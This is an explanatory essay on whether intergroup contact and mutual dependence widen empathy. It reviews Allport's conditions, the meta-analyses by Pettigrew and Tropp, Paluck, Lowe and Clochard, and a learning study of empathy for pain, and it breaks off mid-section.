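# Intergroup contact and interdependence as ways of widening empathy

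## What contact and interdependence are supposed to do

Intergroup contact theory, from social psychology, holds that meetings between members of different groups reduce prejudice under suitable conditions. The psychologist Gordon Allport put this claim into its best-known form in 1954. A much older idea is that people treat others better when they need them, as partners in work, trade or marriage. Both ideas bear on the question of whether concern for others can spread beyond a person's own group, and what makes it spread. The question now extends to AI systems, since long cooperation with people might or might not lead such a system to give weight to human welfare.

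An ingroup is the group a person counts as their own, and an outgroup is one they count as other. Prejudice is a negative attitude toward people because of the group they belong to. Intergroup contact is interaction between members of different groups, usually face to face.

### The gap in concern

People respond less to the suffering of outsiders than to that of their own group. In *Brief empathy interventions online can decrease but not increase empathic tendencies*, Tagesson, Wallin and Pärnamets (2025) asked 994 Americans who had voted in the 2024 presidential election to read about two families in financial or medical trouble, one that had voted Democrat and one that had voted Republican. Among participants who had first read only a neutral text about financial investments, empathy was 0.29 standard deviations (SD, a measure of how spread out the answers are) higher for the family that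 shared their party, or about 0.4 points on a seven-point scale. These voters still felt empathy for the other side, and their average rating across both families was about 5.5 out of 7.

Behaviour can differ more sharply than ratings. In *Identity and Emergency Intervention* (2005), Levine, Prosser and colleagues staged an accident for 45 Lancaster University students who supported the football club Manchester United. Each student filled in questionnaires about his team and then walked alone past a grass bank, where a jogger slipped, clutched his ankle and shouted in pain. Among the students who noticed him, 12 of 13 stopped to help when he wore a Manchester United shirt, 4 of 12 when his shirt was plain, and 3 of 10 when he wore the shirt of Liverpool, United's great rival. The samples are small, and the hidden observers who scored the students knew which shirt the jogger would wear, but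 neither seems likely to explain so large a difference between the United and Liverpool shirts.

The jogger got no less help in a Liverpool shirt than in a plain one, so the gap came from extra help for the insider. *Empathic Conservatives and Moralizing Liberals*, a study of empathy across party lines, found by contrast that participants felt as much empathy for a neutral person as for a fellow partisan, and less for an opponent. The first pattern calls for bringing outsiders into the group, and the second for removing antipathy toward them.

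Group boundaries move easily. In *Behavioral Investigation of the Influence of Social Categorization on Empathy for Pain*, assigning people to arbitrary groups was enough to bias their empathy for pain toward the ingroup. Levine and his co-workers also widened a boundary by repeating the staged accident with other Manchester United supporters, this time using questionnaires about being a football fan in general. Help now extended to rival fans, but much less to people who didn't appear to be fans. Eight of 10 participants helped the man in the Manchester United shirt and 7 of 10 helped the Liverpool supporter, but only 2 of 9 helped the man in the plain shirt.

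### Four outcomes that can change separately

Talk of "better relations" between groups runs together four different results.

| Outcome | What it means | What would show it |
|---|---|---|
| Restraint | Not harming outsiders | Fewer attacks, insults or acts of discrimination |
| Liking | Enjoying or approving of outsiders | Warmer ratings, friendships |
| Empathic concern | Feeling for another's suffering that includes a wish for it to stop | Compassion for a person in trouble |
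| Costly weight | Counting an outsider's welfare even at one's own expense | Money, time or safety given up for the outsider |

Restraint is the least demanding outcome because it only requires people not to harm members of another group. The students who walked past the injured Liverpool supporter met that standard. Liking is closer to what prejudice scales measure, but a person can enjoy a group's company without being troubled by its misfortunes. Empathic concern also differs from understanding how someone feels, since a swindler can understand a victim's feelings very well without caring about them.

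Empathy and giving also do not always change together, and either can fall without a clear change in the other. Tagesson and colleagues told some participants that empathy is a limited resource. When 745 Black and white Americans read about a poor man of the other race, those given this message reported about a quarter of a standard deviation less empathy than a control group, yet both groups gave away about 40 pence of a £1 bonus. In a second experiment, another 745 people read about a man of their own race. The drop in reported empathy was too uncertain to count, but donations were about 40 pence with the message and 50 without it. The statistical support for these differences is weak, so they justify little more than caution about inferring generosity from reported compassion.

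White (2016) examined survey evidence on white Americans' racial attitudes in the 1940s and found that prejudice fell somewhat while opposition to egalitarian policies generally did not. People also favor insiders when cooperating requires a personal sacrifice. *In-group favoritism in cooperation* (Balliet, Wu and De Dreu, 2014) pooled experiments on cooperative decisions and found a small to medium advantage for ingroup members.

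An agent's circle of concern is the set of beings whose welfare it gives weight to for their own sake. The sacrifices an agent makes for others come closest to showing who is in that circle. But a merchant may spend heavily on a customer's comfort and care only about the next order, in which case the customer is outside the circle.

### From ships and housing projects to Allport

American writers of the 1930s and 1940s disagreed about what contact between Black and white people would do. Müller, Ninković and colleagues, in *Intergroup Contact Theory*, quote a 1934 warning that contact would breed suspicion, fear and resentment, and a 1946 claim that isolation lets prejudice grow like a disease. Some early data supported the pessimists. Pettigrew (1998), in *Intergroup Contact Theory*, cites a 1936 study of northern white students in Alabama, whose prejudice against Black people rose on average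 with each year they spent in the South.

In the mid-1940s the sociologist Brophy surveyed white sailors of the US Merchant Marine, some of whom had served in mixed crews. Their racial attitudes were more closely related to their experience at sea than to their birthplace or schooling. Men who had never sailed with a Black crewmate showed the most prejudice, and men who had done so on four or more voyages showed the least. In 1945 the Army placed Black platoons in white infantry companies, where, according to the National WWII Museum, their bravery under fire won the respect of white soldiers in adjacent platoons. *Utilization of Negro Manpower in the Army*, an operations research study that accompanied an Army policy decision of 1951, concluded that resistance to integration fell as units gained experience of it. Many officers had not expected white soldiers to come to respect Black soldiers,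 though respect for a man's fighting ability falls short of concern for his welfare.

Deutsch and Collins (1951) interviewed white housewives in desegregated public housing projects in New York and in similar segregated ones in Newark. Pettigrew reports that 75% of the women in the desegregated projects favoured interracial housing, compared with 25% in the segregated ones. Asked about the faults of Black people, women in the segregated projects offered stereotypes such as "dangerous", while those in the desegregated projects mentioned personal troubles such as feelings of inferiority. Wilner and colleagues (1955) found that favourable attitudes developed in a third of the white tenants who only exchanged greetings with Black neighbours, half of those who had conversations with them, and three quarters of those who dealt with them in several ways. Local opinion also mattered. White tenants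 in the mixed projects expected their white neighbours to approve of friendliness toward Black people, while those in the segregated projects feared being ostracised for it.

Allport drew on this early field research in *The Nature of Prejudice* (1954). Psychologists usually summarize his view as four conditions:

1. Both groups have equal status within the situation, whatever their standing outside it.
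2. They pursue common goals.
3. They reach those goals by cooperating, without competition between the groups.
4. Authorities, law or custom support the contact.

Allport's own wording, which Faith & Belief Forum's *Intergroup Contact Theory* (2020) reproduces, is looser than the list. Equal status and common goals are the core. Institutional support "greatly enhanced" the effect but was not strictly required. He wanted contact that leads people to perceive "common interests and common humanity". He also made an exception for prejudice "deeply rooted in the character structure of the individual", which summaries tend to omit.

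Later researchers added to Allport's four conditions, including a common language, voluntary participation and a prosperous economy. Pettigrew objects that a theory can never be refuted if its list of conditions can always grow. The objection has some force even against the original four. London's public transport handled the introduction of Black workers badly, and white workers responded with hostility. Pettigrew counts the case as support for Allport because the key conditions were missing, but that is fair only if someone can tell beforehand which conditions a situation meets. He proposes separating essential conditions from merely helpful ones, since most studies find some benefit even where some of the conditions are absent.

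### Mutual need and the expanding circle

Contact theory also involves interdependence, because common goals and cooperation make each side's results depend on what the other does. Players on a mixed team, for example, need one another to win. The idea that needing one another makes people gentler is far older than social psychology, and Montesquieu applied it to commerce in 1748. It applies most strongly when there is complementarity, meaning each side supplies something the other needs and cannot easily provide for itself.

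Depending on someone can give people a reason not to harm him even if they don't care about him. A farmer who relies on the only blacksmith in the valley would be worse off if the smith were hurt, so he has a reason to avoid conflict with him even if he despises him. The farmer might come to care about the smith if years of good results made him glad to see the smith do well, or if regular visits let him see the smith's troubles up close. Neither has to happen, and dependence can also cause resentment or let the less dependent side pressure the other.

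In exchange mutualism, both sides benefit only because each needs what the other supplies. In care mutualism, they benefit because at least one side gives weight to the other's welfare. An observer may be unable to tell which kind a farmer and a smith have while they still need each other. If a cheaper smith opens nearby, or the farmer learns to make his own ploughs, he no longer needs the first smith, but he may still help him if he cares about his welfare.

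The philosopher Peter Singer gave a different account of moral growth in *The Expanding Circle* (1981). He argued that evolution explains why people first cared about kin and members of small groups who returned favours, and that reasoning then extended this concern to others. People who must justify their conduct to one another have to offer reasons that others can accept, and "because it benefits me" is not such a reason. Once a person grants that his own interests count for no more than his neighbour's, he will struggle to defend limiting his concern to his tribe or his species.

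Singer's route doesn't depend on contact or exchange, so it can reach animals and distant strangers who have nothing to trade. Its weakness is motivation, since a person may accept that a stranger's pain matters equally and still not help. Contact and interdependence might provide that motivation, but perhaps only toward people one has met, or only for as long as one needs them.

### Neighbours and distant partners

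Contact and dependence often occur together, as they did on Brophy's ships, where crewmates lived side by side and relied on one another for safety. In such settings, either could change attitudes, so cases with only one of them are worth examining closely.

Neighbours can greet each other and perhaps talk without either household's income or safety depending on the other's. Sometimes they have no contact at all. Pettigrew and Tropp (2008), in *How does intergroup contact reduce prejudice?*, treat proximity as necessary but not sufficient for contact, and exclude studies that only infer interaction from the mix of people in an area. Surveys of more than 3,800 people in France, Britain, the Netherlands and West Germany in 1988 support this view. Living in a mixed neighbourhood made people more likely to have a friend from another group, and people with such friends showed less prejudice. Pettigrew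 found no direct link between living in a mixed neighbourhood and prejudiced feelings.

Distant trade, by contrast, creates interdependence without contact. A coffee drinker in Oslo and a grower in Ethiopia depend on each other through a chain of dealers and never meet. If drought ruins the grower, the drinker sees a higher price. Self-interest may give him a reason to want peace and good harvests in Ethiopia, but the transaction doesn't show him a person in trouble. If such trade widens concern at all, it must do so through something other than acquaintance.

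### Reading the numbers

Researchers often report the link between contact and prejudice as a correlation, *r*, which runs from −1 to 1. Across 515 studies Pettigrew and Tropp give an average of −0.21, the minus sign meaning that more contact goes with less prejudice. Experiments more often report a difference between groups in SD units, written *d*. Leaving the sign aside, the conversion is

*d* = 2*r* / √(1 − *r*²)

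With *r* = 0.21, the formula gives *d* = 0.42/√0.9559, or about 0.43. It treats the sample as two groups of equal size, one with more contact and one with less. If prejudice follows a bell curve in both, the average member of the high-contact group is less prejudiced than about two thirds of the low-contact group. The difference is noticeable, but the groups still overlap a great deal. A 0.43 SD fall in prejudice would not cancel the 0.29 SD gap in voters' empathy, because the scales measure different things.

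The conversion changes the units but does not show that the association is causal. People who dislike a group tend to avoid it, so those who report plenty of contact may have been more tolerant from the start. Among Wilner's tenants, friendly conversations may have improved attitudes, or friendlier tenants may have started the conversations. Pettigrew used the European surveys to estimate both directions at once. The path from prejudice to outgroup friendship was −0.137, and the path from friendship to prejudice was −0.210. Prejudice seems to reduce friendship, and friendship seems to reduce prejudice more strongly, though these estimates depend on the statistical model being right.

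Studies of people who had little choice about contact are more convincing, and Pettigrew includes those of the sailors, the police and the housing tenants in this group. Even in these studies, people may have had some control over their contact. A white sailor who hated his first voyage with a mixed crew might have avoided a fourth, and his absence would make the men with four voyages look more tolerant. Following the same people over time reduces this problem. Assigning contact at random reduces it more, because prior tolerance then no longer affects who meets whom.

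Even with good assignment, every case of contact or mutual need leaves open which outcome changed, toward whom, and for how long. Generalization is the spread of a changed attitude from the individuals met to their whole group. Pettigrew also asks whether the change carries over to new situations and to outgroups that had no part in the contact. Brophy's sailor, home after his fourth voyage, might only refrain from insulting his Black crewmate, or he might like the man, grieve at his injury, or lend him a month's pay. He might extend any of this to Black sailors on other ships, to Black families on his own street, or to nobody else, and the change might last for a week ashore or for the rest of his life.

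## The pooled evidence on contact, from 515 studies to pre-registered experiments

A meta-analysis converts the results of many studies to a common scale and averages them, usually giving more weight to the more precise ones. Since 2006, four large meta-analyses have estimated how much contact reduces prejudice. All four found an average reduction, but it is smaller when the criteria for including studies are stricter. The reduction is about 0.4 standard deviations across studies of every design and closer to 0.1 in pre-registered experiments, in which researchers publicly record their main outcomes before analysing the results.

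### The review of 515 studies

In *A Meta-Analytic Test of Intergroup Contact Theory* (2006), Pettigrew and Tropp pooled 515 studies from 1940 to 2000, with 713 separate samples and about 250,000 people in 38 countries. About half the samples concerned race or ethnicity. They included studies that treated contact as the possible cause, measured the prejudice of individuals, and involved face-to-face interaction between members of distinct groups. Their six-year search found 88 unpublished studies, most of them dissertations.

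The average correlation was −0.21, or 0.43 SD, and more contact went with less prejudice in 94% of the samples. But only 5% of the studies were true experiments, which assign contact at random, so the correlation might have arisen because tolerant people sought out contact. The association was stronger where people had no choice about taking part (*r* = −0.28) than where they had full choice (*r* = −0.22), the opposite of what Pettigrew and Tropp reasoned such self-selection would produce. It was stronger still in the true experiments (*r* = −0.34, or about 0.7 SD).

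Most of the studies described the contact too briefly for anyone to rate Allport's four conditions one by one, so Pettigrew and Tropp compared 134 samples from programmes designed to meet the conditions with all the others. The average effect was about 0.60 SD in the programmes and 0.42 SD in the other samples. Part of this gap arose because the programmes tended to use better measures, but some of it remained after adjusting for that. Within the programmes, neither equal status nor common goals nor cooperation made a detectable difference by itself. Pettigrew and Tropp concluded that the conditions help in combination and that contact can reduce prejudice without them.

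Their most encouraging result was that the effect of contact extended beyond the people met. Converted to SD units, the average effect was 0.47 for attitudes toward those people and 0.44 for attitudes toward their whole group, a difference that chance could easily produce. It was still 0.39 for attitudes toward outgroups that had no part in the contact, though this figure comes from only 18 tests.

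### How selective reporting inflates an average

An average of published results can be too high even if every study in it was conducted honestly. Suppose contact really reduces prejudice by 0.1 SD, and many teams test this, each with 50 people who have contact and 50 who do not.

1. Chance makes the results vary. The standard error, a measure of how far an estimate typically lands from the truth, is √(2/50) = 0.2 SD. Many teams will therefore find an effect near zero or below it, and a few will find a large one.
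2. By convention, a result is statistically significant if it lies at least 1.96 standard errors from zero, which here means 0.39 SD. About 7% of the teams will find a benefit that large.
3. If only those teams publish, the average published effect will be about 0.48 SD, nearly five times the truth.
4. If a fifth of the other teams publish too, the average will fall to about 0.19 SD, which is still almost double the truth.

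Publication bias can arise because journals prefer striking results or because researchers never write up dull ones, which is known as the file drawer problem. It distorts the results of large studies much less. With 1,000 people in each group, an effect of only 0.09 SD is significant, and the significant results would average about 0.13 SD. Publication bias therefore tends to make small studies report larger effects than big ones. This pattern suggests publication bias but doesn't prove it, since the programmes in small studies might also be more intensive.

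In p-hacking, the selection happens within a single study. Suppose that contact has no effect and a researcher measures ten unrelated outcomes. Each has a 2.5% chance of showing a significant improvement by luck, so the chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.975¹⁰, or about 22%. An article about that outcome would report a benefit that doesn't exist. Trying different control variables or dropping inconvenient participants can have the same result. P-hacking often leaves a cluster of results just beyond 1.96 standard errors.

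Pettigrew and Tropp looked for publication bias in several ways, and most of their checks found little sign of it. The unpublished studies even showed a slightly stronger association than the published ones. In one check, however, they estimated that many small studies with weak effects were missing, and correcting for them brought the overall association close to zero.

### Experiments under stricter rules

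*The Contact Hypothesis Re-evaluated* (2019), by Paluck, Green and Green, included only studies that assigned contact at random and measured outcomes at least a day after the contact began. Only eight research reports from the 2006 collection met both requirements. Newer work brought the total to 27 studies, of which 19 were done in the United States and 13 used college students. No study of racial or ethnic contact included anyone over 25, although the theory grew out of research on adult sailors, soldiers and tenants.

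The average effect was 0.39 SD, close to the earlier figure, and 24 of 27 comparisons favoured contact. But smaller studies reported larger effects, and a line fitted through the results predicts an effect of about zero for a study of unlimited size, though with a very wide margin of error (−0.46 to 0.43). The three studies with pre-analysis plans, in which researchers set out in advance how they will analyse their data, averaged 0.016 SD, while the rest averaged 0.451 SD. Three studies are too few to settle much. The overall average also depends on whom the prejudice is against, and falls to 0.20 SD without the studies of prejudice against disabled people.

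Pettigrew and Tropp found larger effects in more rigorous studies, while Paluck and colleagues found the smallest effects in the most transparent ones. These findings can both be right, because the true experiments in the 2006 review had only about 80 participants per sample, and selective reporting inflates the results of small studies most. Random assignment prevents tolerant people from choosing to join the contact group, but it doesn't prevent researchers from leaving disappointing results unpublished.

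Lowe (2025), in *Has Intergroup Contact Delivered?*, addressed publication bias by searching the registries where researchers file their plans, so that an experiment could count whether or not it had been published. Among 2,483 filings up to the end of 2023, he found 53 suitable experiments and obtained results for 41. These covered 39,623 people in 23 countries, about half of them in the Global South. None studied race relations in the United States. He counted only the primary outcomes that researchers had named in advance. Small studies no longer showed larger effects, and results did not cluster just past the threshold for significance. He could not obtain results for 12 experiments, so some selection is still possible.

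Lowe separated contact alone from contact bundled with something else. Comparing a mixed sports team with a single-group team isolates contact because everyone plays, whereas comparing a mixed training course with no course also includes any effect the training itself has on attitudes. Contact alone reduced prejudice by 0.08 SD on average, and bundled programmes reduced it by 0.13 SD. An effect of 0.08 SD would raise the share of people giving a tolerant answer from 50% to 54%.

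In an experiment in West Bengal, researchers offered some Hindu and Muslim boys places at two-week youth camps and put the campers in teams that were either 20% or 50% Muslim. Being in a team with more members of the other religion had no overall benefit. But compared with boys who stayed at home, Hindu campers improved by 0.15 SD and Muslim campers by 0.10 SD on a combined measure, and the gains in friendship lasted at least a year. Lectures on an inclusive idea of the nation may explain some of the camps' success.

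*Reducing Prejudice* (Clochard, 2026) covers a broader sample of 61 randomized experiments on in-person contact, registered or not, with more than 30,000 participants. The average effect was 0.29 SD overall, 0.15 SD in the 24 registered experiments and 0.38 SD in the 37 unregistered ones. In a game where people decide how many of ten tokens to entrust to a partner, 0.29 SD is about one token and 0.15 SD about half a token. Effects have also fallen over time, from 0.76 SD in the four experiments published by 2000 to 0.16 SD in those published since 2021.

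| Review | Studies admitted | Average effect | Pre-registered experiments only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pettigrew and Tropp | 515 studies of any design | 0.43 SD | None |
| Paluck and colleagues | 27 randomized studies with delayed outcomes | 0.39 SD | 0.02 SD (3 studies) |
| Lowe | 41 pre-registered experiments, in person or online | Same as next column | 0.08 SD for contact alone, 0.13 SD for bundled programmes |
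| Clochard | 61 randomized experiments, in person only | 0.29 SD | 0.15 SD (24 experiments) |

Clochard found signs of both publication bias and p-hacking but considers the positive result secure. One correction lowers the average to 0.24 SD and another to 0.17 SD. A simple line fitted to his 209 results, much like the one Paluck and colleagues fitted, gives 0.08 SD for a perfectly precise study. These methods rest on different assumptions, so different estimates are expected. For planning a new programme, the pre-registered experiments are a better guide than any correction, and they suggest an effect of roughly 0.1 SD.

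The remaining gap between Lowe's figures and Clochard's 0.15 SD has several likely causes. Only 18 experiments appear in both reviews. Clochard pooled experiments on contact alone with experiments on bundled programmes, and he used the main outcomes reported in each article, whereas Lowe used the outcomes researchers had registered. The choice of outcomes affects the estimate. For 13 experiments shared by Lowe's review and an earlier version of Clochard's, Lowe's method gave 0.04 SD and Clochard's gave 0.12 SD. Online contact cannot explain the gap, because the seven online experiments in Lowe's review, mostly text chats between supporters of rival parties, had effects about 0.25 SD larger than those of meetings in person.

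Effects also vary around the average. Lowe estimates that about three quarters of future programmes would have a positive effect, and that most effects of contact alone would fall between −0.2 and 0.35 SD. Neither he nor Clochard could explain much of this variation.

### Do Allport's conditions help?

Lowe found that experiments that met Allport's conditions did no better than those that didn't. Even long in-person contact that met all four conditions had an average effect of only about 0.05 SD, which suggests that bad design does not explain the small effects.

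Norwegian military training is a demanding test because recruits have equal rank, work toward common goals and live together under an authority that enforces cooperation. They spend more than a thousand hours together over eight weeks. In one experiment, soldiers who shared a room with members of ethnic minorities came to think better of immigrants' work ethic, but were no more likely to think that immigrants make Norway a better place to live. In another, men who shared rooms with women became more egalitarian, but the effect had disappeared six months later.

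More oddly, Clochard found that experiments that online participants rated higher on common goals had smaller effects. He had the participants rate how far each experiment met each condition, on a scale from 0 to 100. A common-goals score ten points higher went with an effect 0.07 to 0.10 SD smaller, depending on the model.

These results do not show that common goals do harm. The correlation was close to zero when Clochard used his own ratings or ChatGPT's, and he tested so many characteristics that a few would probably correlate with the effects by chance. Every experiment scored between 43 and 86 on common goals, so the data include no cases of contact without them. Organizers may also put the most effort into common goals where they expect the most hostility, which would make the goals look harmful even if they helped.

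Experiments that vary a condition at random avoid this last problem, and they give Allport's conditions more support. In Mexico, researchers paired supporters of opposing parties for a ten-minute task. They told some pairs that both partners' answers would count equally toward the reward, and told others that only one partner's answers would count. Both versions made people more tolerant at first, but the effect lasted only for pairs with equal status. In Lowe's own experiment with cricket leagues in India, playing alongside men of other castes helped, but playing against them did not. The conditions seem to improve contact, but meeting them doesn't guarantee a large effect.

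### From the people met to the whole group

Contact would do little to widen empathy if it changed attitudes only toward the people met. In the 2006 meta-analysis, effects on attitudes toward the whole outgroup were almost as large as effects on attitudes toward those individuals. Lowe's results are less encouraging. In experiments that measured both, contact improved outcomes involving the people met by 0.14 to 0.20 SD more than outcomes concerning the outgroup at large, which is a big gap given an average effect of about 0.1 SD.

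Clochard found no clear gap between contact's effects on attitudes toward the people met and on attitudes toward the whole outgroup. He writes that contact seems to work slightly better on the former, but his separate averages are 0.23 SD for the people met and 0.30 SD for the whole outgroup. In a model that compares the two directly, the effect for the whole outgroup is 0.02 SD lower, with a standard error of 0.14. That estimate is too imprecise to rule out either a gap as large as Lowe's or no gap.

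Lowe's review compared outcomes within the same experiment, so the participants and programme were the same on both sides, while Clochard's separate averages come largely from different experiments. Only 11 of Clochard's 61 papers measured attitudes or behaviour toward the people met, and eight of those date from 2020 or later, when effects of every kind were smaller. Older experiments with large effects mostly measured attitudes toward the whole group, which raises the whole-group average. Eight of his 29 outcomes about people met come from the cricket leagues, including the harm done by playing against other castes, which Lowe's review leaves out because he had not registered it as an outcome.

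Lowe's comparison is better for this purpose, but it rests on only six experiments with contact alone and six with bundled programmes. Some of its outcomes are also almost bound to show larger effects for the people met. For example, a participant's count of outgroup friends can easily rise when an experimenter has just introduced him to several potential friends. Generalization probably weakens with distance from the people met, but nobody yet knows by how much.

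One reason contact might fail is that people treat a likeable outsider as an exception, which psychologists call subtyping. A Hindu who enjoys working with one Muslim colleague may decide that he is unlike other Muslims. Meeting many Muslims would make that harder. Chakraborty, Lowe and two others tested this by assigning Hindus to work either with the same Muslim for six days or with a different one each day. Working with the same person created more social and economic ties, but beliefs about Muslims in general changed only among Hindus who worked with several. Neither arrangement changed how Hindus behaved toward Muslims in general.

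### Survey answers and costly choices

Most of this evidence concerns what people say. Of Clochard's 209 outcomes, 152 are answers to survey questions, such as whether disabled people are "often grumpy". Someone who has just completed a friendly exercise with an outsider can guess which answer the researchers hope for, and loses nothing by giving it.

Effects seem to shrink when money is at stake. Within the same experiments, Lowe found that contact changed paid choices and observed behaviour by almost 0.1 SD less than it changed survey answers, although for bundled programmes the difference could be due to chance. In Clochard's sample, effects averaged 0.30 SD for survey answers and 0.14 SD for games in which participants share or entrust money. Effects on actions outside the laboratory, such as choosing a roommate, averaged 0.34 SD, but a person may choose a roommate he likes without being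 willing to give anything up for him. None of these reviews gives a separate average for empathic concern. Their evidence is mainly about liking, and much less about whether people will make sacrifices for an outsider.

### When contact goes badly

Early contact research mostly studied friendly or carefully organized meetings. Negative contact, which people experience as hostile, humiliating or unpleasant, can increase prejudice. *Negativity Bias in Intergroup Contact* (Paolini, Gibbs and colleagues, 2024) pooled 238 samples with 152,985 people. Positive contact was associated with less prejudice and negative contact with more, and the association was stronger for negative contact.

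They explain the imbalance by what people do after a first meeting. A student who enjoys talking to a foreign classmate will probably talk to him again, and will learn that he is sometimes funny and sometimes dull. If the first conversation goes badly, the student may avoid the classmate and never find out that he was having a bad day. Later meetings therefore moderate good first impressions, while bad ones tend to last. On this account, the imbalance can arise even if people give good and bad experiences equal weight, as long as they are free to avoid each other.

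The imbalance was greater where people could opt out of contact and where they had reasons to, such as existing prejudice or the outgroup's low status. But 86% of the samples came from surveys that questioned people only once, so the direction of cause is uncertain. A person who dislikes a group may remember an ordinary encounter with one of its members as hostile. In most surveys, people also report more positive contact than negative, so many mildly good meetings may outweigh a few bad ones.

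This affects how far the experiments apply to ordinary life. An organizer who assigns people to a mixed class or team also keeps them there, so contact can continue after a bad first day, whereas people on a street or in a shop can leave. Exposure without interaction can also do harm. When researchers placed Spanish speakers at commuter train stations in the United States, other passengers became more prejudiced. Paluck and colleagues left that experiment out of their main average because it involved no real contact, while Clochard included it.

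Even friendly, well-run contact occasionally backfires. In Lebanon, researchers assigned Lebanese and Syrian teenagers to mixed or separate classes for a 12-week programme of psychological and social support. Two weeks after it ended, those from mixed classes held less prejudiced attitudes but were five percentage points less likely to attend an event about the other group's culture. The Lebanese, the dominant group, accounted for the drop. The researchers suggest that the participants had had enough contact for a while, so the drop may not reflect hostility.

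### Years of friendship

Contact researchers make a serious argument that the experimental effects are small because most of the experiments are too short to test the kind of contact that matters. The median contact in Lowe's sample lasted one hour, and half of the programmes introduced each participant to a single outsider. Pettigrew had argued in 1998 that contact works best when it gives people the chance to become friends, which can take months or years. The 2006 review offers modest support for this view. Where researchers measured contact by friendship, the average correlation with prejudice was −0.25, compared with −0.21 for other measures.

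So far, longer programmes haven't done better than shorter ones, although they should if this is right. Lowe found no link between the length of contact and its effect. In Clochard's sample, the average effect was 0.27 SD for contact lasting a day, 0.32 SD for contact lasting up to a month, and 0.29 SD for anything longer. In a study of more than 2,000 pupils in rural Hungary, a change to the seating plan put some Roma and non-Roma pupils side by side for several hundred hours, with no detectable effect on discrimination or friendship. A vocational course in Afghanistan gave locals over 300 hours with migrants and did not change their attitudes, even eight months later.

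These results are evidence against the idea that more hours are enough, but they don't refute the reply. Experimenters can make people share a desk or a room, but they can't make them become friends. If only a few of the pairs become close, even a large change in those people will barely affect the overall average. Comparing the friends with the rest would bring back the original problem, because open-minded people may be more likely to make friends.

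Researchers can follow friendships as they form by surveying the same people repeatedly. In a simple analysis, they check whether people with more contact in one year are less prejudiced the next, after allowing for how prejudiced they were at the start. This can mislead if people differ in lasting ways. Someone with an open temperament may consistently make more outgroup friends and be less prejudiced than other people, without either causing the other. In a stricter analysis, researchers compare each person with their own average, and test whether prejudice falls after a year in which that person had more contact than usual.

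The two models can produce different results from the same survey, and a benefit that appears only in the simple one may be due to temperament. But comparing people with their own average misses some benefits of contact, including those that contact researchers expect to be largest. If a childhood friendship made someone less prejudiced for life, and the survey began when he was 30, his tolerance would already be part of his average, so the model would not detect the friendship's effect.

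## How people learn to feel an outsider's pain

Few contact experiments measure empathy, so much of what researchers know about how it changes comes from laboratory studies of learning. In one, a stranger with a Balkan name repeatedly appeared to give up money to spare Swiss men from electric shocks. Afterwards, the men showed a stronger brain response to the pain of a different Balkan man.

### A costly favour from a stranger

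Hein, Engelmann and colleagues (2016) recruited 40 Swiss men with an average age of about 23 for *How learning shapes the empathic brain*. People of Balkan descent are a large minority in Switzerland, and public debate often treats their presence as a problem. Before entering the scanner, the participants rated Swiss men more favourably than Balkan men. The experiment then had three parts.

1. Each participant saw signals on a screen showing when a Swiss man and a Balkan man received painful shocks to the hand, 18 times each. Both men were working for the researchers.
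2. The participant then faced 20 shocks himself. Each time, another man could give up five francs to cancel the shock, and he did so 15 times. Chance decided whether this helper had a Balkan or a Swiss name.
3. The participant again saw signals of other people's shocks, this time to a new Swiss man and a new Balkan man.

The researchers used functional MRI, which tracks blood flow as a sign of brain activity, and focused on the anterior insula, a region that responds when people see someone in pain. At first it responded more strongly to the Swiss man's pain than to the Balkan man's. The response to a Balkan man's pain then rose among participants with a Balkan helper. It did not change detectably among those with a Swiss helper, although they escaped just as many shocks, so relief alone can't explain the rise.

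The Balkan man in the last part was new, so the change had spread beyond the helper to at least one other person. How much further it would spread is unknown, because the researchers tested it with only one new person, in the same session, and their elaborate cover story kept them from repeating the test later.

A brain response is also only partial evidence of empathic concern. Participants who scored higher on an empathic concern questionnaire showed a stronger insula response to Swiss people's pain before the favours began (*r* = 0.39). But the anterior insula also responds to surprising events, so some of the later increase might reflect attention rather than sympathy. *The neural underpinnings of intergroup social cognition*, which pooled brain-imaging studies, located the stronger response to ingroup suffering in the medial prefrontal cortex, not the insula. Hein and colleagues report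 no test of whether participants would give up money or comfort for a Balkan stranger. Such a sacrifice would have been better evidence that they cared about his welfare.

### Learning from surprise

Hein and colleagues explain the change with a rule from the study of reward learning. A person places some value on a partner, which here means how well he expects the partner to treat him. If the partner does better than expected, the value rises, and if he does worse, it falls. The gap between outcome and expectation is the prediction error, and a learning rate, *α*, determines how much of that gap the person takes on board:

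new value = old value + *α* × (outcome − old value)

The researchers set *α* at 0.3, a common choice, and found similar results with 0.2 and 0.4. They used each man's own rating of Balkan or Swiss men as the starting value.

To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose help counts as 100 and refusal as 0, and a man initially values a Balkan stranger at 30 and a Swiss stranger at 60.

| | Balkan helper | Swiss helper | Gap |
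|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 30 | 60 | 30 |
| After one favour | 51 | 72 | 21 |
| After a second favour | 65.7 | 80.4 | 14.7 |
| After a refusal | 46.0 | 56.3 | 10.3 |

The first favour from the Balkan man adds 21 points and the second adds 14.7, because it is less surprising. In the experiment, too, brain responses to prediction errors in the first five trials best predicted how much a man's response to Balkan pain would change. Hein and colleagues traced most of this to the first two favours, but they advise against taking the exact number seriously.

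The rule covers only expectations. To connect it to empathy, Hein and colleagues assume that good surprises make a man feel warmly toward his helper, and that this warmth makes him more responsive to the pain of people like the helper. Their data fit that sequence. Men with stronger responses to prediction errors showed a larger change in their response to the pain of Balkan people, and growing warmth toward the helper statistically accounted for the link. This evidence is weaker than the main result because the researchers randomly assigned the helper's name but not the strength of each man's learning signal, and only 20 men had a Balkan helper. Engineers train some AI systems with similar update rules, but a rising value in such a system need not involve any feeling for anyone.

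### Which side of the gap moves

In the last row of the table, a refusal lowers both values, but it lowers the Swiss man's more because people expected more of him. Each time both men behave the same way, the gap between their values shrinks by 30%, whether the outcome is good or bad. A smaller gap may therefore mean that someone has warmed to outsiders or that his own group has disappointed him.

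Hein's research group has since found both. Its closest follow-up, *Learning from ingroup experiences changes intergroup impressions* (Zhou, Lindström and colleagues, 2022), measured impressions of people rather than empathy for their pain. Ingroup and outgroup members relieved participants' pain equally often. Participants' bias in favour of the ingroup shrank, and the occasions when ingroup members failed to help contributed especially strongly to this change.

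Zhou, Lindström and colleagues (2025) later ran a larger experiment with money, reported in *Learning reduces ingroup bias more with perceived losses than gains across cultures*, on 112 Swiss and 100 Chinese men. In one version, the participant began each round with nothing, and another person gave him either five francs (or yuan) or nothing. In the second version, he began with ten, and the other person took either five or all ten. He ended with five or nothing in both versions, but the second felt like a loss.

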